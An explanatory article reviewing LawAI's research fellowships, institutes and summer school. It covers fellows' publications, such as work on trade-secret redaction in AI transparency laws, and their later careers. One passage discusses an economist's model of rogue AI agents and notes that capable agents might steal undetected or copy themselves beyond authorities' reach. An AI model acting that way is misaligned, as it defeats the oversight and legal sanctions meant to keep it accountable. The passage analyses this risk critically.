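### The winter fellowship and other programs

LawAI ran its first Winter Research Fellowship in 2026. Fellows on the US track could work remotely for at least eight consecutive weeks between January 26 and May 8, at the same $1,500 a week as in summer. Eligibility was much the same as in summer, but the work was full time and those months cover most of the spring semester at US law schools, so the fellowship probably suited practicing lawyers and recent graduates better than students. The second winter round on the EU-law track runs from February 1 to April 9, 2027, with the same weekly stipend and relocation payment as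 in summer.

The Summer Institutes are much shorter and take far more people. About 80 attended in Airlie, Virginia, from July 11 to 15, 2025, and LawAI planned for about 90 in nearby Warrenton from July 15 to 18, 2026. The 2025 speakers included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, and participants discussed liability, insurance and export controls in small groups. The 2022 Institute in Oxford had admitted students from around the world, but the 2026 Institute was open to US lawyers, law students and academics. LawAI covered travel, food and lodging, and 2026 fellows on the US track got a place automatically.

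LawAI's *Summer School on Law-Following AI* was for people at an earlier stage. It offered 10 to 15 places in Cambridge on June 9 and 10, 2026, to undergraduates, graduate students and recent graduates in law, AI and related fields. Participants would discuss the basic questions about the law-following AI proposal in a seminar, just before LawAI's annual workshop on the subject for more experienced researchers. LawAI provided meals but expected participants' universities to pay for travel where they could.

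The Law & AI Academic Fellowship, which took applications until July 31, 2026, is for people who want to become law professors in the US. LawAI pays fellows $130,000 a year for two years to write articles and prepare for the academic job market, with no obligation to teach. The fellows may hire seasonal fellows as research assistants. LawAI chooses academic fellows partly for their research interests, but promises that once hired, they may pick their own questions, publish without its approval and disagree with it in public. LawAI makes no such promise in its calls for summer fellows, whose projects it expects to fit its mission.

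## What fellows produced and where they went

Former fellows have published law review articles, organized a conference, started a fellowship in Kenya, and taken jobs at LawAI and in government. Most public information about these results comes from LawAI or, for the early years, the Legal Priorities Project (LPP), and both chose which results to report.

### The first two cohorts

Two of the 15 fellows from 2021, Matthijs Maas and José Villalobos, joined the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) as full-time researchers. In early 2022, LPP advertised four senior researcher positions and received 79 applications, about half of them from professors, but hired only Maas. LPP explained that most applicants were still very new to its priorities, and a summer fellowship was one way to learn about those priorities.

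As a fellow, Maas worked on a series of posts about strategies for governing transformative AI. After joining the staff, he began a handbook comparing 15 approaches, including how each was supposed to work and the historical cases for and against it. He had already written a doctoral thesis on AI governance, so he would probably have worked in the field anyway. The fellowship more likely affected where he worked, and he is still at LawAI.

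Villalobos finished the report on lawsuits and existential risk in 2022. LPP kept it internal, but it informed LPP's later work on biological risks. Villalobos now leads work on multilateral governance at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI and other powerful technologies.

Two other early fellows brought new people into the field. Cecil Abungu, from the 2020 cohort, won grants and started the ILINA Fellowship in Nairobi for exceptional students in Africa. Amal Sethi, a 2021 fellow at the University of Hamburg, worked with LPP to organize a conference on longtermism and law in June 2022. According to LPP, Sethi got the idea after engaging with longtermism during the fellowship. About 30 people attended, and Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, published a selection of their work. Eight months later, one group of participants reported that it had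 used feedback from the conference to improve a paper on human rights and AI safety, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* then accepted. LPP thought the conference had perhaps covered too many subjects.

LPP also lists two law review articles by Colin Bradley, a 2021 fellow, as fellowship projects. The *Yale Law Journal* published "Solidarity, Legitimacy, and the Janus Double Bind," while the *Stanford Law Review* published an article on the Constitution's Petition Clause. In the Stanford article, Bradley used the First Amendment right to petition the government to defend total-population apportionment, in which states draw electoral districts by counting every resident, including children and noncitizens who can't vote.

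That subject is far from existential risk. A longtermist would have trouble extending an argument for representing people who can't vote to future generations, because people who don't exist yet can't send petitions either. Bradley's success shows that LPP chose a talented scholar and let the scholar write, but it is much weaker evidence that the program served LPP's own goals.

As a fellow, Alasdair Phillips-Robins looked for ways to represent future generations in US democracy, and this inspired a paper that won first prize in LPP's 2022 writing competition. It examined how US agencies should handle catastrophic risk when they weigh the costs and benefits of a new rule. An agency that can't estimate the probability of a disaster may leave the disaster out of its calculation, which amounts to treating the probability as zero. The judges did not know who had written the submissions, and no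 LPP staff took part in the judging, so the prize is better evidence of quality than LPP's own praise would be. LPP conceded that bad timing and coordination problems might limit the competition's impact.

LPP gave two different years for Phillips-Robins's fellowship. Its overview of the programs lists Phillips-Robins in the 2020 cohort, while its review of 2022 dates the fellowship to 2021. LPP had more reason to check the year in the overview, which sorts former fellows by cohort, but that does not settle the question.

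Some projects led to work that LPP could use directly. Daniel Bertram's study of extreme climate change became a chapter of LPP's research agenda, shortly before LPP turned to AI. Piotr Bystranowski continued working with LPP's researchers on an experiment with real judges. Each group of judges would decide the same cases about catastrophic risk under a different law, so that the researchers could see which law led to the safest decisions.

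### Work by later fellows

Kevin Frazier wrote what a LawAI profile calls the first open-source syllabus on law and AI, and added recorded lectures from law schools and research institutions. LPP had included a syllabus among its suggested topics in 2023. LawAI doesn't report how many professors have used Frazier's. Frazier also helped draft legislation and worked on comments that LawAI sent to regulators.

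LawAI's profiles of other fellows usually mention a research interest rather than a finished work. Thomas Dorsey's profile, for example, mentions research on partial liability and the incentives of AI companies. A company that expects to pay for only part of the harm it causes may spend too little on preventing it, a familiar problem in economics.

Julius Hattingh, a 2025 fellow on the Legal Frontiers track, published *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* on the legal website Lawfare in September 2025. LawAI lists the article among the Legal Frontiers team's publications. Lawmakers in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois had introduced bills that would make companies publish their safety protocols for the most advanced models, which describe how the companies test for catastrophic risks and what they do about them. All four bills would let companies redact trade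 secrets.

Almost anything can be a trade secret if a company gains a competitive advantage by keeping it secret. Hattingh imagined a developer that invents an efficient safety test, which competitors could copy once they knew the basic idea. The developer could legally black out the whole test, leaving the public unable to judge whether it was any good. A developer could also black out information with only a weak claim to secrecy, because the bills gave the government no clear way to challenge the redaction.

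Hattingh also worried that the bills would make it harder to pass stricter laws later. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and courts treat trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court protected data that the pesticide maker Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency under a promise of secrecy, but not data it submitted after a new law had ended the promise, because the company could no longer reasonably expect secrecy. In 2002, a federal appeals court sided with the tobacco company Philip Morris even though nobody had promised it secrecy, because US law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret. If the first AI laws always protect trade secrets, AI companies may later make the same argument against stricter ones.

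Hattingh proposed forbidding companies from redacting trade secrets when the public needs the information to understand a catastrophic risk, and letting a state's attorney general contest redactions. Hattingh acknowledged that companies would still have a good deal of freedom over what to put in their protocols. A company that wanted to hide a test could describe it so vaguely that there was nothing to redact. The proposal would therefore work best alongside detailed rules about what a protocol must contain.

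Hattingh returned to the subject for LawAI after the fellowship, in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (January 2026). Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had sued California over a law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, with no exception for trade secrets. Hattingh thought xAI would struggle to show that a summary revealed any trade secrets. A company can say that it filters its data without explaining how, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. California's position was weaker for models released between 2022 and the day the law took effect, because their developers could no longer avoid the requirement by staying out of the state.

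Henry Thompson, an economist on the same track, used a simple mathematical model to study rogue AI agents. According to LawAI's 2025 annual report, he found that an agent with goals people would find alien can still behave normally because of budgets and the threat of government sanctions. For example, if an agent wants only more computing power, but has to pay for it and will be cut off for breaking the law, its best plan may be to earn money honestly. Thompson concluded that good institutions can partly replace technical work on an agent's goals.

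The argument depends on whether the constraints hold. A budget does not restrain an agent that can steal money without getting caught, and a sanction does not deter one that can copy itself to a computer the authorities can't reach. The most capable agents would be the most likely to do both, so Thompson's conclusion is more reassuring about ordinary agents than about the ones people worry about most.

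Fellows on the EU-law track have published fewer works under their own names. One told LawAI in 2025 that the "thorough review process in the commentary" had improved their reasoning and writing. The commentary is presumably the *Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, which suggests that at least some fellows spent the summer working on it.

### Where fellows went next

In its call for the 2027 Legal Frontiers track, LawAI writes that earlier summer fellows went on to the US Department of Commerce, the European AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute, leading AI companies, universities and think tanks, including LawAI. These are good places to influence AI policy from. The European AI Office, for example, enforces the rules that the EU-law fellows study. But LawAI gives no names or numbers, so as few as one fellow may have gone to each place.

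The annual report gives one specific example of a former summer fellow entering government, who was due to start at the European AI Office in 2026. LawAI also reported that two of its former research scholars had joined the office in 2025 and that two more had accepted offers. Research scholars are LawAI employees, so their moves are evidence about LawAI as an employer but not necessarily about the fellowship.

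However, Alexandra Jumper, from the US track, and Madalina Nicolai, from the EU-law track, both became research scholars after their fellowships. LawAI tells applicants that a fellowship can lead to full-time work there, and with Maas and Villalobos there are at least four documented cases. This path lets LawAI watch someone work for ten weeks before hiring them, and lets the fellow find out whether they like the work.

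### How much the fellowship changed

Many fellows already had established careers. Before joining LawAI, Jumper had clerked for two federal judges and worked as a lawyer at the State Department. Nicolai had worked on EU digital policy in Brussels and held a fellowship at an AI think tank. LawAI's *Henry Thompson* shows that Thompson was already an assistant professor at the University of Mississippi during the fellowship, so the post LawAI lists for him in its report on former fellows did not result from the program.

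Other fellows also had work experience before the fellowship. LawAI's *Corin Katzke* describes a Harvard law student who had already worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from AI. According to LawAI's *Jennifer Lee*, Lee worked at the Department of Commerce before the fellowship, so that job isn't an example of where fellows went afterward. LawAI's *Aaron Schapiro* profiles a former law firm partner who had been general counsel of three technology companies.

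LawAI can choose people like these because so many apply. Even if it had taken 50 fellows for the summer of 2025, it would have accepted only about 1% of applications. People chosen this selectively would probably do well whatever happened over the summer.

A fairer test would compare fellows with the candidates LawAI narrowly rejected after its last interviews. If 60 percent of former fellows worked on AI law three years later, but so did 50 percent of those candidates, the fellowship would account for roughly ten percentage points, not sixty. LawAI has published no such comparison. It has published an average score of 9.6 for how likely the 2025 EU-law fellows were to recommend the program, but that score doesn't measure whether the program affected their careers.

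Participants' own accounts of what they did differently are more useful, especially when they come months later. The most detailed accounts are from the 2022 Summer Institute rather than the research fellowship. Four months after the institute, the participant who had turned down a corporate law firm was also writing a master's dissertation on how groups make decisions about shared problems. Another had become a research assistant to a barrister and professor, and now planned postgraduate research in law and technology before going into practice or politics. A third had joined a project on biological policy right after the event.

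These people had given up time or money to act on their decisions, which is stronger evidence than a high score on a feedback form. Still, LPP selected the replies, and someone who spends a week at an event about humanity's future may already have had doubts about corporate law. One participant wrote that the Institute had "helped to catalyze thoughts I'd been having" about a change of career. It probably also led others to decide sooner on changes they were already considering.

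Research fellows have said similar things, though usually at the end of their fellowship. One 2021 fellow had felt tied to the field of their doctorate and now saw other possible careers. Hattingh told LawAI that the summer had changed his view of what high-impact research means, and that he was "quite confident" it had changed the course of his career.

Hattingh's case lets us compare the statement with what happened. He had practiced technology and intellectual property law in New Zealand for four years, and LawAI's *Julius Hattingh* shows that he already had a place in Yale's doctoral program in law. He therefore had the legal expertise and the academic job prospects before he arrived. The fellowship seems to have had a modest but believable effect on how he used them, since he applied his knowledge of trade secrets to catastrophic risk from AI and kept writing about AI companies' secrets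 after LawAI had stopped paying him as a fellow.

### The work that outsiders can't read

In February 2024, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum responded to LawAI's *Announcing the Institute for Law & AI's 2024 Summer Research Fellowship* by asking whether LawAI would release a compendium of its fellows' work, since some organizations would want to read it. LawAI replied that it had no specific plans, because the form of the work would depend on each fellow and the intended readers. Fellows might write articles, blog posts, internal reports, or private papers for particular organizations. LawAI promised to put anything publishable on its website.

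There are good reasons to keep some work private. An official may want frank advice about whether a planned rule would survive in court, but would not ask for it if the company that might sue could read the answer. A private memo that stops an agency from making a legal mistake could easily do more good than a law review article.

Because some of the fellows' work stays private, nobody outside LawAI can judge the fellowship by reading its results. The articles by Hattingh could be typical of what fellows write or far better than the rest. Fellows who help with staff projects are even harder to assess because they may publish nothing under their own names. LawAI could keep every memo confidential and still publish how many projects each cohort finished, how many were released and what happened to the others.
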